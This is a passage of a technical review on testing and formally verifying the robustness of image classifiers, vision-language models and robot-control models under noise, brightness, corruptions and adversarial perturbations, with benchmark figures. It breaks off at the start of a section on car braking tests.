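A brightness shift of at most 0.1 moves no pixel by more than 0.1, so every image it can produce is in the noise ball with $\epsilon=0.1$. The ball also contains images that no brightness shift can produce. For example, either kind of change can turn pixels of 0.2, 0.5 and 0.7 into 0.3, 0.6 and 0.8, but only noise can turn them into 0.3, 0.4 and 0.7. A proof against noise of 0.1 is therefore also a proof against brightness shifts of 0.1, but not the reverse. The same is true of contrast changes of up to 10%, which move a pixel by at most $0.1\times(1-0.2585)\approx0.074$.

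### How a verifier reaches an answer

Elboher and colleagues used a verifier called Marabou. It returns "satisfiable" when it finds a counterexample and "unsatisfiable", the desired result, when it proves that none exists. A query that times out is left undecided.

The network's neurons are ReLUs, which output their input if it is positive and zero otherwise. Once a verifier knows which neurons are active, the rest is linear and easy to check. The difficulty lies in the number of possible combinations. Take an invented network with one pixel $x$ between 0.4 and 0.6 and two neurons, $h_1=\max(0,x-0.5)$ and $h_2=\max(0,0.5-x)$, in which the right label leads the wrong one by

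$$0.15-h_1-h_2 .$$

Each neuron can reach 0.1, so a quick estimate that assumes both do so at once gives a lower bound on the lead of $0.15-0.2=-0.05$, which is too low to prove that the lead is always positive. But the two neurons are never active together. If the verifier splits the range at 0.5, a different neuron is zero in each half, so the lead is at least $0.15-0.1=0.05$ in both, which completes the proof.

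Every split can double the number of cases. Brau, Piras and colleagues (2026) note in *Lipschitz Thinking* that complete verification of ReLU networks is NP-complete, so the running time of every known method can grow exponentially with the size of the problem. Many current verifiers therefore rely mainly on quick estimates like the first one above, which may fail to prove a true property.

For brightness, Elboher and colleagues put an extra layer in front of the network that adds one number, $b$, to every pixel, so the verifier has one unknown instead of the 1,024 it has for noise. They also reused results between limits, since a counterexample at one limit is also a counterexample at every larger limit, and a proof at one limit also covers every smaller one. With these rules, they answered 59% of the noise and brightness queries without running the verifier. Each remaining query could take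 up to 22,500 seconds, or just over six hours.

### What the verifier proved

The noise and brightness results cover 1,097 images, because the analysis of the other 48 exceeded its time limit. The contrast results cover all 1,145. The last column gives the resulting bounds on worst-case accuracy for these images.

| Largest change allowed | Proved | Counterexample | Undecided | Worst-case accuracy |
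|---|---|---|---|---|
| Brightness 0.1 | 1,073 | 24 | 0 | 97.8% |
| Brightness 0.5 | 958 | 139 | 0 | 87.3% |
| Contrast 10% | 1,103 | 42 | 0 | 96.3% |
| Contrast 50% | 839 | 306 | 0 | 73.3% |
| Noise 0.05 | 235 | 325 | 537 | 21.4% to 70.4% |
| Noise 0.1 | 14 | 829 | 254 | 1.3% to 24.4% |
| Noise 0.15 | 4 | 1,036 | 57 | 0.4% to 5.6% |

The verifier, Marabou, either proved robustness or found a counterexample for all 1,097 images under brightness changes. At a noise level of 0.05, it left almost half of them undecided, so the worst-case accuracy could be anywhere from poor to moderate. That range is narrower at 0.1 and 0.15, mainly because counterexamples become easy to find. At 0.1, Marabou took about 51 seconds on average to find a counterexample and 31 minutes to complete a proof.

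All these figures leave out the 197 test images that the network misclassifies even when they are unaltered. Over the full test set, worst-case accuracy for brightness shifts of 0.1 is between 80.0% and 83.5%, depending on the 48 unfinished images. For noise of 0.1, it is between 1.0% and 23.5%.

Elboher and colleagues also allowed noise and brightness changes together. The verifier found counterexamples for 325 images with noise of 0.05 alone, 109 with brightness shifts of 0.4 alone, and 533 with both. So for at least 99 images, it found a counterexample only when both changes were allowed. Similarly, many of the handwritten digits failed only when a rotation was combined with a shift.

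### Whether the result is reassuring

Elboher and colleagues conclude that the classifier is much more sensitive to noise than to brightness or contrast. They find this reassuring because engineers can reduce some camera noise with filters, knowledge of the camera and continuous quality checks, whereas brightness and contrast change with weather, time of day and scenery, which vary without limit. They acknowledge that some noise also comes from operating conditions, such as low light.

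The comparison at equal limits is weaker evidence than it looks. The noise ball contains every brightness shift of the same size, so no network could have more counterexamples for brightness than for noise, and only the size of the difference is a finding about this network. A comparison at unequal limits is more informative, and it shows that the network tolerates uniform shifts well. A brightness shift of 0.5 lies far outside the noise ball of 0.05, yet it produced 139 counterexamples, while the noise produced at least 325.

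The 829 counterexamples provide little evidence of how often camera sensor noise would cause an error, because that noise is mostly random. By the earlier calculation for larger images, a chosen pattern on 1,024 pixels moves an image about 32 times as far towards a flat decision boundary as random changes of the same size. Filters designed for sensor noise may therefore do nothing against a chosen pattern.

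The noise ball also contains changes caused by weather and light. For example, a shadow that darkens half of an image by 0.1 lies inside the ball, but it is neither a uniform brightness shift nor a contrast change. A proof against noise of 0.1 would cover that shadow, but the verifier found one for only 14 images. For most of the others, these results don't show whether a shadow would cause an error. The 1,073 brightness proofs cover only a uniform change over the whole image, which is a small part of how outdoor light can vary.

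### Three definitions of robustness

The Airbus study required the label to stay the same. Casadio, Komendantskaya and colleagues (2021), in *Neural Network Robustness as a Verification Property*, compare this requirement with others that researchers use under the same name. Let $z(x)$ be the list of scores that a network gives the classes for image $x$, and let $x'$ be any image within distance $\epsilon$ of $x$. The three main definitions are

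$$\begin{aligned}
\text{classification robustness:}\quad & \text{the correct class has the highest score in } z(x'),\\
\text{standard robustness:}\quad & \lVert z(x')-z(x)\rVert\le\delta,\\
\text{Lipschitz robustness:}\quad & \lVert z(x')-z(x)\rVert\le L\,\lVert x'-x\rVert .
\end{aligned}$$

Lipschitz robustness implies standard robustness. If the scores change by at most $L$ times the change in the image, and the image changes by at most $\epsilon$, then the scores change by at most $L\epsilon$. The reverse is not true, because a network can satisfy the standard definition and still change its scores abruptly near the original image.

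Neither classification robustness nor standard robustness implies the other. Suppose a network gives an ambiguous digit a 51% probability of being a 7. If a tiny change to the image lowers this to 49%, the label may switch to 9 although the output has barely changed, so standard robustness can hold while classification robustness fails. If the tiny change instead raises the probability to 91%, the label stays the same but the output changes a lot, which can violate standard robustness. For such a digit, Casadio and colleagues regard the small change in output as acceptable and the large one as the error.

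The two definitions are linked when the network is confident. If no score can change by more than $\delta$ and the correct class leads by more than $2\delta$, the label cannot change, because the correct class can lose at most $\delta$ and any other class can gain at most $\delta$. Casadio and colleagues also define strong classification robustness, which requires the correct class to keep a probability above a threshold. A threshold of 0.52 guarantees classification robustness, since no other class can exceed 0.48. With a threshold below one half, another class can have a higher probability, so the guarantee can fail.

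### Random samples and proofs

Casadio and colleagues trained small networks on 28-pixel-wide images of clothing and 48-pixel-wide images of German traffic signs. They trained some normally and others with an added penalty for violating one of the definitions. They then used Marabou to try to prove each property on 200 test images with $\epsilon=0.1$.

| Share of images proved | Clothing: ordinary | Clothing: standard penalty | Clothing: Lipschitz penalty | Signs: ordinary | Signs: standard penalty | Signs: Lipschitz penalty |
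|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Classification robustness | 1.5% | 2.0% | 34.0% | 0.5% | 3.0% | 4.5% |
| Standard robustness | 0.5% | 65.8% | 100% | 0% | 24.0% | 97.0% |
| Lipschitz robustness | 0% | 0% | 0% | 0% | 0% | 0% |

Training for the stronger Lipschitz property gave the best results on the weaker standard one. The settings help explain this, since the Lipschitz penalty used $L=10$, which limits the change in the scores to 1 at $\epsilon=0.1$, while the standard property allowed a change of 10.

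Whether a network counts as robust also depends on the definition. The clothing network with the standard penalty has standard robustness on 65.8% of the images, but the verifier could prove that the label stays correct on only 2.0%. A developer who reported the first figure as "proved robust" would mislead most readers.

When Casadio and colleagues drew random images from the ball around each test image, 100% satisfied standard robustness and more than 98% satisfied strong classification robustness. The verifier proved only 0 to 1.5% for the ordinary networks, so the gap appears to be almost 100 points. The researchers call the sampling results deceptively high and do not discuss them in detail.

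The two sets of figures are not a matched comparison, however, so they do not establish how large the gap was for any one network. The paper does not name the network behind the sampling figures. The gap for standard robustness would be about 100 points if that network had ordinary training, but there might be no gap if it was the clothing network with the Lipschitz penalty. The networks in the attack tests had 100 neurons in their first layer, while those in the proofs had only 30 because Marabou could not easily handle more. The verification results do not include strong classification robustness, so the sampling figure for that property has no direct counterpart. Sampling also estimates an average case, while verification estimates a worst case.

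Lipschitz robustness could not be proved for any of the networks, and Casadio and colleagues judged proving it infeasible for the verifiers of the time. Part of the difficulty is that the definition compares two outputs of the same network. Marabou still had no built-in support for such comparisons when Kessler, Komendantskaya and colleagues (2025) wrote *Neural Network Verification for Gliding Drone Control*, so they had to work around this.

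Designers can avoid the problem by building a network whose constant $L$ they know in advance. If each layer can at most preserve the distance between two inputs, so can the whole network, and $L$ is 1. When pixel changes and score changes are both measured by their largest value, the label is then certain to stay the same within a radius of

$$\frac{\text{highest score}-\text{second-highest score}}{2L}.$$

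A lead of 0.3 with $L=1$ guarantees the label for all changes up to 0.15, and the calculation takes one run of the network. The formula is much less useful for an ordinary network. If each of ten layers can double a distance, the bound is $L=1{,}024$, and the same lead guarantees the label only for changes up to about 0.00015. Brau and colleagues write that attention, the central operation in transformers, has no finite $L$ in its usual form. They know of no transformer with guarantees as large as those of convolutional networks.

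### A certified classifier that people disagree with

A proof guarantees only the property that someone specified, which may be the wrong one for the task. *Fundamental Tradeoffs between Invariance and Sensitivity to Adversarial Perturbations* (Tramèr, Behrmann and colleagues, 2020) showed this with a classifier of handwritten digits. The classifier's developers had proved that it would correctly label at least 87% of the test digits under every change of up to 0.4 per pixel. The proof assumes that no such change alters the correct label.

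To test the assumption, Tramèr and colleagues tried to change the digit itself. Starting from an 8, for example, their program searched for the most similar training image of another digit, allowing small rotations and shifts, and altered the 8 to look more like that image, within the limit. One of the researchers also altered 50 digits by hand in an image editor that enforced the same limit. Forty people then labelled a mixture of altered and unaltered digits.

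At a limit of 0.4, the program's alterations changed which digit people saw in 37% of cases, and the handmade alterations did so in 88%. A case counted if at least 70% of the people agreed on the same new label. The certified classifier kept the original label on 96% of the program's images, as expected from the proof. But it agreed with the people on only 63% of those images and 12% of the handmade ones.

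The proof is mathematically correct. Suppose an altered image $x^*$ lies within the certified distance of an 8, but people read it as a 3. The certificate guarantees that the classifier still answers 8, which is an error. Tramèr and colleagues call this excessive invariance, meaning that the classifier ignores changes that matter.

A limit of 0.4 easily allows such changes, because a black pixel can rise to 0.4 and a white one can fall to 0.6, enough to draw a faint new stroke and fade an old one. A classifier that first rounds every pixel to black or white would erase both alterations. *Exploiting Excessive Invariance caused by Norm-Bounded Adversarial Robustness* (Jacobsen, Behrmann and colleagues, 2019) describes such a classifier, which is highly robust by the usual measure. The paper shows two images that people read as different digits but that become identical after rounding.

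Training for robustness can make this problem worse. Among the digits that people relabelled at a limit of 0.3, a standard network agreed with the people on 33%, while a network adversarially trained for that limit agreed on none. A smaller limit would reduce the damage but also leave out harmless changes that a good classifier should ignore. No simple measure of distance avoids this conflict. Tramèr and colleagues prove that finding a measure that always places images of the same class closer together than images of different classes is as hard as solving the classification task.

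The digits are an extreme case because the certified limit is so large, but the same check applies to the runway images. A distant person may occupy only a few of the 1,024 pixels, and strong noise could hide them from a human observer too. A counterexample is evidence against the classifier, and a proof is evidence for it, only if people can still recognise the object.

### Verification tools in 2025 and 2026

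Since the Airbus study, the tools have become faster and more numerous. An annual competition compares them on shared networks and properties. Eight teams took part in 2025 (Kaulen, Ladner and colleagues, 2025, *The 6th International Verification of Neural Networks Competition (VNN-COMP 2025)*), and eleven teams took part in 2026, with thirteen tools (Ladner, Kaulen and colleagues, 2026, *The 7th International Verification of Neural Networks Competition (VNN-COMP 2026)*). The 2026 winner, α,β-CROWN, computes bounds quickly on graphics processors and splits the problem where the bounds are too loose. The competition allows at most six hours for all the queries in a benchmark combined, slightly less than Elboher and colleagues allowed for a single query.

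In the competition's scoring, a correct proof or counterexample earns 10 points, an undecided query earns none, and a wrong result loses 150 points. Even with this penalty, the organisers found that two contradictory answers could both count as correct. Earlier competitions had allowed for rounding errors by accepting counterexamples that were very slightly outside the stated limits. One tool could therefore prove a property while another received credit for a counterexample outside those limits.

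In 2026, the altered input had to stay within the limits with no tolerance. If the network's output violated the property only within a tolerance of 0.0001, the counterexample still earned points but could no longer overturn another tool's proof. Ladner and colleagues acknowledge that this does not fully solve the problem, because many proofs assume exact arithmetic while the network computes with rounded numbers. For an image very close to the decision boundary, the answer can depend on the software that runs the network.

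In aviation, proofs still cover only part of what a developer needs to know. *On the Applicability of Safety Nets* (2026) reports that Reluplex, an early verifier, proved ten properties of small collision-avoidance networks, but the computation required grew exponentially with network size. According to *Mechanistic Interpretability for Learning Assurance of a Vision-Based Landing System* (2026), developers often end up assessing a network only by its results on held-out data. *LARD 2.0* (2026) reports that Kouvaros and colleagues have gone beyond classifiers and verified networks that locate key points in an image, from which a landing system calculates the aircraft's position and orientation.

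### Proofs for a moving camera

The changes in the Airbus study altered pixel values and left the camera where it was. Durand, Gariel and colleagues (2026), in *Lipschitz Optimization for Formal Verification of Homographies*, extended verification to changes in the camera's position and angle. Durand and Gariel work at Joby Aviation, an aircraft developer. Their method applies to flat surfaces such as runways, road markings and traffic signs. When a camera moves, the point $(u_0,v_0)$ in the old image of a flat surface appears in the new one at

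$$u=\frac{H_{11}u_0+H_{12}v_0+H_{13}}{H_{31}u_0+H_{32}v_0+H_{33}},\qquad
v=\frac{H_{21}u_0+H_{22}v_0+H_{23}}{H_{31}u_0+H_{32}v_0+H_{33}},$$

where the numbers $H_{ij}$ depend on the camera's movement. The division produces perspective, which makes nearer parts of the surface look larger. Rotations and shifts of the image itself are the special case in which the divisor is always 1.

As the camera turns, a single pixel might go from black to white to grey while the edge of a sign passes over it. Verifiers need straight-line limits on such a curve. Durand and colleagues fit lines above and below it using sample angles, and then have to make sure that the curve does not cross them between the samples. For this they calculate how fast the value can change. Suppose the quantity they need to limit is 0.30 at 0 degrees and 0.34 at 1 degree, and it cannot change by more than 0.1 per degree. Its highest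 possible value in between is

$$\frac{0.30+0.34}{2}+\frac{0.1\times1}{2}=0.37 .$$

If that limit is too loose, they divide the interval and repeat the calculation. They then move the lines far enough apart to guarantee that the curve lies between them, and pass the lines to the verifier.

The method was up to 89% faster than earlier work and gave limits up to 7% tighter. It revealed systematic weaknesses to camera movement in networks from the verification competition, and practical vulnerabilities in a classifier that judges whether a runway is visible. The proofs require a known lens and a surface that nothing blocks as the view changes. A runway largely meets these conditions, but the vehicles and people that the Airbus prototype has to recognise are not flat. For such objects, the equations are exact only if the camera turns without changing position, which a camera on a taxiing aircraft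 rarely does.

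## Vision-language models and robots under changed images

Elboher and colleagues could verify a runway classifier with roughly 8,000 neurons. Vision-language models have billions of weights, and researchers often test them the same way they test image classifiers, with fixed lists of corruptions like those in ImageNet-C.

A vision-language model takes an image and a written question and returns text. Its image encoder, usually a vision transformer, turns the image into lists of numbers, which a language model processes together with the question. A vision-language-action model uses similar parts to control a robot. It takes camera images, an instruction such as "put the bowl on the plate" and usually the measured position of the robot's arm, and returns the arm's next few movements. Both kinds of model inherit the weaknesses of their image encoders. The language model can sometimes compensate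 for these weaknesses, because the wording of a question often reveals part of the answer.

### One bad setting among 133

*VLM-RobustBench* (Saxena, Suglia and Minervini, 2026) tested eleven openly available models from four families, with 4 to 30 billion weights. It applied 42 types of corruption at three levels of severity, plus seven on-or-off changes such as turning the image upside down, for a total of 133 settings. The main comparison covers nine models and two sets of multiple-choice questions: 869 from MMBench, which mostly require looking at the image, and 532 from MMMU-Pro, which require more specialist knowledge and reasoning.

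They also asked each question without the image to see how much a model needs it. Qwen3-VL-8B's accuracy on MMBench was 48.2 percentage points higher with the image than without it. Its average loss over the 133 settings was 5.2% of that gain, or about 2.5 points. The third column of the table gives the same calculation for all nine models. The last two columns give the loss in the worst setting and in the worst of the 42 mild ones.

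| Model, on MMBench | Unchanged | Average loss | Worst setting | Worst mild setting |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Qwen3-VL-4B | 88.4% | 1.9 | 26.3 | 7.0 |
| Qwen3-VL-8B | 90.2% | 2.5 | 30.2 | 8.3 |
| Qwen3-VL-30B | 90.7% | 1.7 | 29.4 | 6.1 |
| InternVL3.5-4B | 86.3% | 3.5 | 30.5 | 10.8 |
| InternVL3.5-8B | 89.1% | 3.3 | 31.7 | 9.6 |
| InternVL3.5-14B | 86.6% | 2.7 | 29.4 | 9.5 |
| Molmo2-4B | 88.5% | 2.4 | 33.1 | 7.4 |
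| Molmo2-8B | 88.4% | 2.1 | 33.9 | 6.3 |
| Gemma-3-12B | 85.3% | 2.8 | 32.1 | 10.7 |

Every model loses at least 26 points of accuracy in its worst setting, even though the average losses are small. A 30-point loss in one of the 133 settings adds only 0.23 points to the average, and such large losses are rare. Depending on the model, accuracy falls by more than a tenth of its original value in only 5 to 13 settings, while most of the mild settings lower it by a point or less.

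Strong upsampling, which enlarges the image six times by computing new pixels between the old ones, was the worst setting on MMBench for all nine models. Strong elastic distortion, which warps the image locally, came second and lowered scores by 23 to 29 points. The upsampling result is hard to interpret. Enlarging an image removes nothing from it, so the damage may depend on how the software crops or shrinks the result to fit the model's input, but the published settings give only the scale factor. The result still matters to developers because a resizing step in ordinary software could reduce accuracy more than fog or snow.

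The worst-setting figures use the same setting for every question, so they still overstate worst-case accuracy. Qwen3-VL-8B answers 60.0% of the questions correctly after strong upsampling, but these include some that it got wrong on the original images. It answers at most 57.8% correctly both before and after upsampling, so its worst-case accuracy over all 133 settings is no higher than that and probably lower.

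### Why a mild change can do more harm than a strong one

At the mild level, glass blur was the most harmful change for eight of the nine models. It imitates frosted glass by displacing pixels over short distances and blurring the result, and it lowered scores by 8.1 points on average. Strong JPEG compression is easy to see, yet it lowered scores by only 0.3 points for the Qwen models and 0.6 for the InternVL models.

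Saxena and colleagues suggest that the difference arises because vision transformers process images in patches, and the encoder has learned what a patch usually looks like. Compression and brightness changes leave edges and shapes in place, while glass blur and elastic distortion move them within and between patches. This explanation fits the ranking of the corruptions, but the study did not test it by changing the encoder.

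Glass blur also did less harm as its severity increased. The Qwen models lost 7.0 points at the mild level, 5.6 at the middle level and 4.1 at the strong level. In the published settings, the strength of the blur rises with each level. If pixels are displaced by the same amount throughout, a stronger blur may smooth out the disorder that disrupts the encoder, though Saxena and colleagues do not examine this.

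Severity predicts accuracy loss better within one type of corruption than across types, because no common scale relates a mild glass blur to a strong compression. Within a type, the rank correlation between severity and loss was 0.71 on MMBench and 0.34 on MMMU-Pro. The loss shrank at least once as severity increased in 30% of cases on MMBench and 56% on MMMU-Pro. Chance probably explains some of the MMMU-Pro reversals, since even a one-question difference, worth 0.19 points, counts as a reversal.

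Some losses may not be errors of perception. Turning the image upside down lowered MMBench scores by 10.3 points, inverting its colours by 10.1 and mirroring it by 6.9. But mirroring swaps left and right and makes text hard to read, and inverting the colours changes colours that a question may ask about. Because the benchmark keeps the original answer key, a model that correctly describes the mirrored image can lose a point, much as the certified digit classifier disagreed with people when a small change altered the digit.

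A small loss of accuracy on changed images can also be misleading if the model makes little use of the images. Having the image raises accuracy by an average of 46.7 points on MMBench but only 11.9 on MMMU-Pro, so a model that ignored the image would look very robust on MMMU-Pro. Qwen3-VL-4B even scored about half a point higher on changed MMMU-Pro images than on the originals, but having the image raised its accuracy by only 7.1 points, so the result is weak evidence of how well it handles changed images.

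### Corruptions and optimised changes on the same models

*Visual CoT Makes VLMs Smarter but More Fragile* (Xu, Wang and colleagues, 2025) tests two models with 7 billion weights each, LLaVA-1.5-7b and VisCoT-7b, on both corruptions and changes optimised to cause errors. Saxena and colleagues did not search for such harmful changes. The paper focuses on visual chain of thought, a method in which the model first marks the region of the image that matters for the question, crops it, and then answers from the crop and the full image together.

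They used eight corruptions from ImageNet-C and four attack methods. Three of the methods search an epsilon-ball for the change $\delta$ that moves the encoder's output $h$ furthest:

$$\max_{|\delta_i|\le\epsilon}\ \lVert h(x+\delta)-h(x)\rVert^2,$$

with $\epsilon$ between 1/255 and 8/255. The fourth weighs the movement of $h$ against the size of the change. The table shows the accuracy of VisCoT-7b on four sets of questions. The averages over the corruptions and over the attacks are calculated from the individual scores.

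| Questions about | Method | Unchanged | Corruptions: average | Corruptions: lowest | Attacks: average | Attacks: lowest |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Photographs containing text (TextCaps) | direct | 56.0% | 57.2% | 51.0% | 31.8% | 17.0% |
| | cropping | 68.0% | 57.0% | 51.0% | 34.1% | 20.0% |
| Birds (CUB) | direct | 58.0% | 61.8% | 56.0% | 56.0% | 54.0% |
| | cropping | 76.0% | 70.3% | 58.0% | 67.0% | 64.0% |
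| Scanned documents (DocVQA) | direct | 11.5% | 8.4% | 5.0% | 8.1% | 5.0% |
| | cropping | 26.5% | 21.7% | 11.5% | 11.4% | 7.1% |
| Receipts (SROIE) | direct | 10.0% | 7.4% | 4.0% | 2.6% | 0.4% |
| | cropping | 34.8% | 27.0% | 12.0% | 11.0% | 2.0% |

The gap between basic and stronger tests is widest on photographs containing text. When VisCoT-7b answered directly, it was as accurate on corrupted images as on the originals, so testing only with corrupted images would have revealed no weakness. A projected gradient descent attack reduced its accuracy from 56% to 17%.

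By contrast, the attacks had little effect on the bird photographs. With cropping, the lowest score was 58%, under an ordinary reduction in contrast, compared with 64% under an attack. Similarly, on photographs containing text, 14.6% of LLaVA-1.5-7b's direct answers were correct under zoom blur, compared with 19.0% under an attack using projected gradient descent.

One reason may be that the search uses neither the question nor the right answer. It pushes the encoder's output away from its original value, which may not affect the information needed to answer the question. A search aimed at the answer could do more harm. The scores are also noisy. The bird scores are all multiples of 2%, which suggests about 50 questions, and several of these scores rise under corruption. The corruptions and attacks belong to different perturbation families, so the gap between them reflects both the kind of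 change and the search.

Cropping raised accuracy on changed images in 79 of 96 comparisons, but the relative loss in accuracy was also larger in 70 of them. Xu and colleagues attribute the larger losses to the intermediate step, in which the model marks the region to crop. When a corruption makes the model mark the wrong region, the crop leaves out the evidence for the answer. Accuracy fell most where the marked regions moved furthest from the correct ones.

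Adding a separate network, Grounding DINO, as a remedy raised accuracy by 6% on average. The network finds regions that match the words of the question and supplies them as extra crops. The attacks targeted the original image encoder, not the added network, so the improvement does not show how well the combined system would withstand an attack designed for it.

### Errors that cancel out in the accuracy score

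When image corruption makes some right answers wrong and some wrong answers right, accuracy shows only the net change. Sui, Li and colleagues (2025), in *Diagnosing Corruption-Induced Reliability Failures in Vision-Language Models*, built a test called Bench-C to separate the two kinds of change. They started from 4,000 multiple-choice questions, kept 849 on which small models' answers changed under corruption, and applied 19 types of corruption at five levels. They recorded the probability that each of 13 models gave to every answer option.

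| Answer on the original image | Answer on the corrupted image | Share of all cases |
|---|---|---|
| right | right | 39.9% |
| right | wrong | 12.0% |
| wrong | right | 4.8% |
| wrong | wrong | 43.2% |

Corruption turned a right answer wrong in 12.0% of cases and a wrong answer right in 4.8%, so accuracy fell by 7.2 points although nearly 17% of cases changed. Among questions that a model had answered correctly, 23% of the corrupted versions produced a wrong answer. These rates are much higher than a random sample of questions would give, because Sui and colleagues chose questions that react to corruption. On any test, though, the drop in accuracy can be smaller than the share of cases that changed, and a developer can check for this by comparing the answers to each question with and without corruption.

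An answer can also stay right while the model becomes less sure of it. Sui and colleagues measure the mismatch between confidence and correctness as

$$C=\big|\,\mathbf 1[\text{answer right}]-p_{\max}\big|,$$

where $p_{\max}$ is the probability of the chosen option. Suppose a model gives the right answer with a probability of 0.9 on the original image and 0.5 on a foggy one. Accuracy is the same, but $C$ rises from 0.1 to 0.5, and slightly thicker fog might change the answer. A wrong answer given with a probability of 0.9 has a $C$ of 0.9, so the measure also registers confident errors.

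The hidden weakening was small. $C$ rose by an average of 0.019 where the answer stayed right, compared with 0.679 where a right answer became wrong. These averages may hide larger shifts on some questions, but judging by them, errors cancelling out is the more serious problem with accuracy scores.

As corruption became more severe, the models' option probabilities improved on questions they had answered wrongly, but the damage on questions they had answered correctly grew faster. Sui and colleagues interpret this as instability, since it is hard to see how stronger blur could supply evidence for the right answer.

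### Whether larger or newer models do better

Larger models do not consistently narrow the gap. In the tests by Saxena and colleagues, InternVL3.5's average loss on MMBench fell from 3.5 points with 4 billion weights to 2.7 with 14 billion, but its loss in the worst setting barely changed. Qwen3-VL's loss in the worst setting was higher with 30 billion weights than with 4 billion. However, the 30-billion version uses only 3 billion of its weights at a time. Two or three sizes per family are also too few to establish a trend.

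A more capable model can lose more accuracy when images are changed, enough to erase most of its advantage. On unchanged images from MMMU-Pro, a version of Qwen3-VL-8B that reasons at length before answering scored 50.0%, against 35.2% for the version that answers directly. In their respective worst settings, the reasoning version lost 23.1 points and the direct version lost 9.0, which left them at about the same accuracy, 26.9% and 26.2%.

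The same pattern appears in Bench-C, where Qwen2.5-VL had the highest accuracy on the original images, 66.7%, and the largest drop on the corrupted ones, 11.5 points. It was still the most accurate model on the corrupted images, so a buyer who wanted the most correct answers under those corruptions would choose it despite the larger drop.

*BRUCE* (Rehman and Shafique, 2026) tested vision-language models on science and mathematics questions with blurred, low-contrast, rotated or cropped images. A ninefold difference in model size made little difference to robustness. On school chemistry, accuracy fell from 85.1% to 84.0% for InternVL2.5, which has 8 billion weights, and from 87.2% to 84.2% for Qwen2.5-VL, which has 72 billion. On mathematics, the larger model lost 1.0 percentage point and the smaller lost 2.5.

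Rehman and Shafique's results for commercial models are weaker evidence. Claude Opus 4.7 fell from 58.5% to 43.6% on the school chemistry questions, the largest loss of any model on that set. But it also scored 0% on the unchanged images of a harder chemistry set, where guessing would normally get a few answers right. Rehman and Shafique got the same result on repeated runs and reject the idea that their set-up was at fault. Even so, a score that low suggests that something other than the model's skill at chemistry or ability to interpret images affected the answers, perhaps their format. That makes the losses measured with the same procedure hard to trust.

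### Robots that act on what they see

A vision-language model answers once, whereas a robot acts, sees the result and acts again. An early mistake can leave the arm in a position that was rare in training, which makes the next mistake more likely. But the robot can also recover, for example by reaching again after missing an object. Accuracy on single images does not determine how often a robot completes its task, so testers have to run the robot through the full task.

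*LIBERO-MOR* (Chen, Li and colleagues, 2026) tested seven publicly available vision-language-action models in simulation. Each model controlled a robot arm in 40 household tasks, such as opening a drawer and putting a bowl inside. The researchers applied 22 kinds of perturbation, one at a time, each at three levels of severity. Ten kinds affect the camera image, four the wording of the instruction, three the measured position of the arm, three the execution of its movements and two the objects in the scene. With five starting conditions per task, each model made 200 attempts without perturbation and 13,200 with it.

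| Model | Unchanged | Perturbed | Share of success kept |
|---|---|---|---|
| π0.5 | 97.0% | 62.7% | 64.6% |
| TBD-VLA | 95.5% | 59.5% | 62.3% |
| GR00T-N1.7 | 95.0% | 57.4% | 60.4% |
| AVA-VLA | 95.0% | 49.7% | 52.3% |
| CogACT | 94.0% | 58.3% | 62.1% |
| OpenVLA-OFT | 92.5% | 48.6% | 52.6% |
| UniVLA | 79.0% | 39.7% | 50.2% |

The unchanged tasks are too easy to separate most of these models. Five of them score within 3 points of each other on those tasks, but their scores spread over 13 points under perturbation. CogACT rises from fifth place to third and AVA-VLA falls from a tie for third to fifth, while the top two and bottom two keep their places.

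Covering part of the image did the most harm. An opaque shape hid 10%, 20% or 40% of the camera's view, and the models kept an average of 32.7% of their original success rate. A model that normally succeeds in 95% of attempts would succeed in about 31%. Delays also lowered every model's success rate. When each movement command arrived one, three or five control steps late, the models kept an average of 47.7% of their original success rate; at five steps, they kept between 15.7% and 44.5%. Five steps last a quarter of a second on a robot that receives 20 commands a second. No classifier test would reveal this weakness, because the delay doesn't change the image.

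The averages again hide large differences between models. Under mild, medium and strong motion blur, OpenVLA-OFT kept 60.5%, 28.6% and 2.2% of its normal success, while TBD-VLA kept about 68% at all three levels. Adding one irrelevant clause to the instruction reduced OpenVLA-OFT to 0.5% of its normal success and AVA-VLA to 1.6%, while the other five models kept at least 60%. A developer who knows the cameras will shake should therefore compare the models on motion blur rather than on the overall score, which weights every kind of perturbation equally.

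### From a fixed suite to a worst case

LIBERO-MOR applies the same fixed set of perturbations to every model, and none is chosen to make a particular model fail. For example, the shape that covers the camera image has a random position, but a search could place it over the object the arm is reaching for.

A model's worst-case success is the share of starting situations in which it succeeds under all 66 combinations of perturbation and severity. Even without a search, the results put a tight upper limit on this share. Strong motion blur left π0.5, the best model, with 0.5% of its normal success, or one successful attempt in 200. Its worst-case success is therefore at most 0.5%, compared with an average of 62.7%. The same limit holds for TBD-VLA, which almost always fails when arm-position measurements are missing, and for OpenVLA-OFT because of the irrelevant clause. Models with the same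 limit can still differ in practice. In a workplace with little camera shake and reliable position sensors, the failures of π0.5 and TBD-VLA might never occur, while OpenVLA-OFT could still fail because a person added a remark to the instruction.

Other robot benchmarks use different perturbations. According to Chen and colleagues, the closest earlier work is a 2026 study by Guo and colleagues, which applied 17 perturbations to actions, observations, surroundings and instructions and also proposed a training method to resist them. LIBERO-Plus and VLA-Arena also use structured robustness tests. Because the perturbations differ in strength, a model's score on one suite does not predict its score on another.

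It is uncertain how far these figures apply to physical robots. Chen and colleagues ran every attempt in a simulator and left real robots to later work. They also applied one perturbation at a time, whereas a vibrating arm may blur the image and disturb its own position readings together. Combining rotations with shifts, or noise with brightness changes, caused failures that neither change caused alone, so real conditions could be harder than the test suite. They could also be easier if strong blur or five-step delays are rare on a well-maintained robot.

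The comparisons between models may carry over to physical robots better than the success rates, because all seven models faced the same conditions. But Chen and colleagues also gave them the same control settings, including a limit of 220 steps per attempt, and a model might do better with the settings its developers chose. Running a few of the same perturbations on a physical arm, with each model in its usual configuration, would show whether CogACT's advantage over AVA-VLA holds outside the simulator.

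## Cars on the road: pedestrian braking and traffic-sign recognition

Cars on sale can be tested more completely than a simulated robot arm or the models in driving challenges that researchers run without a vehicle. A tester can drive a car towards a dummy or a road sign and record whether it brakes or displays the sign. The result depends on the camera, the network that detects people or signs, the software that combines the network's outputs over time, and the brakes or display. A component error is a mistake by one of these parts, such as the network missing a stop sign in one video frame. A system failure is a wrong final result, such as the car hitting the dummy. Many component errors never cause a system failure because the network gets the next frame right. Testers often can't tell from a system failure which component went wrong.

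### The standard braking test

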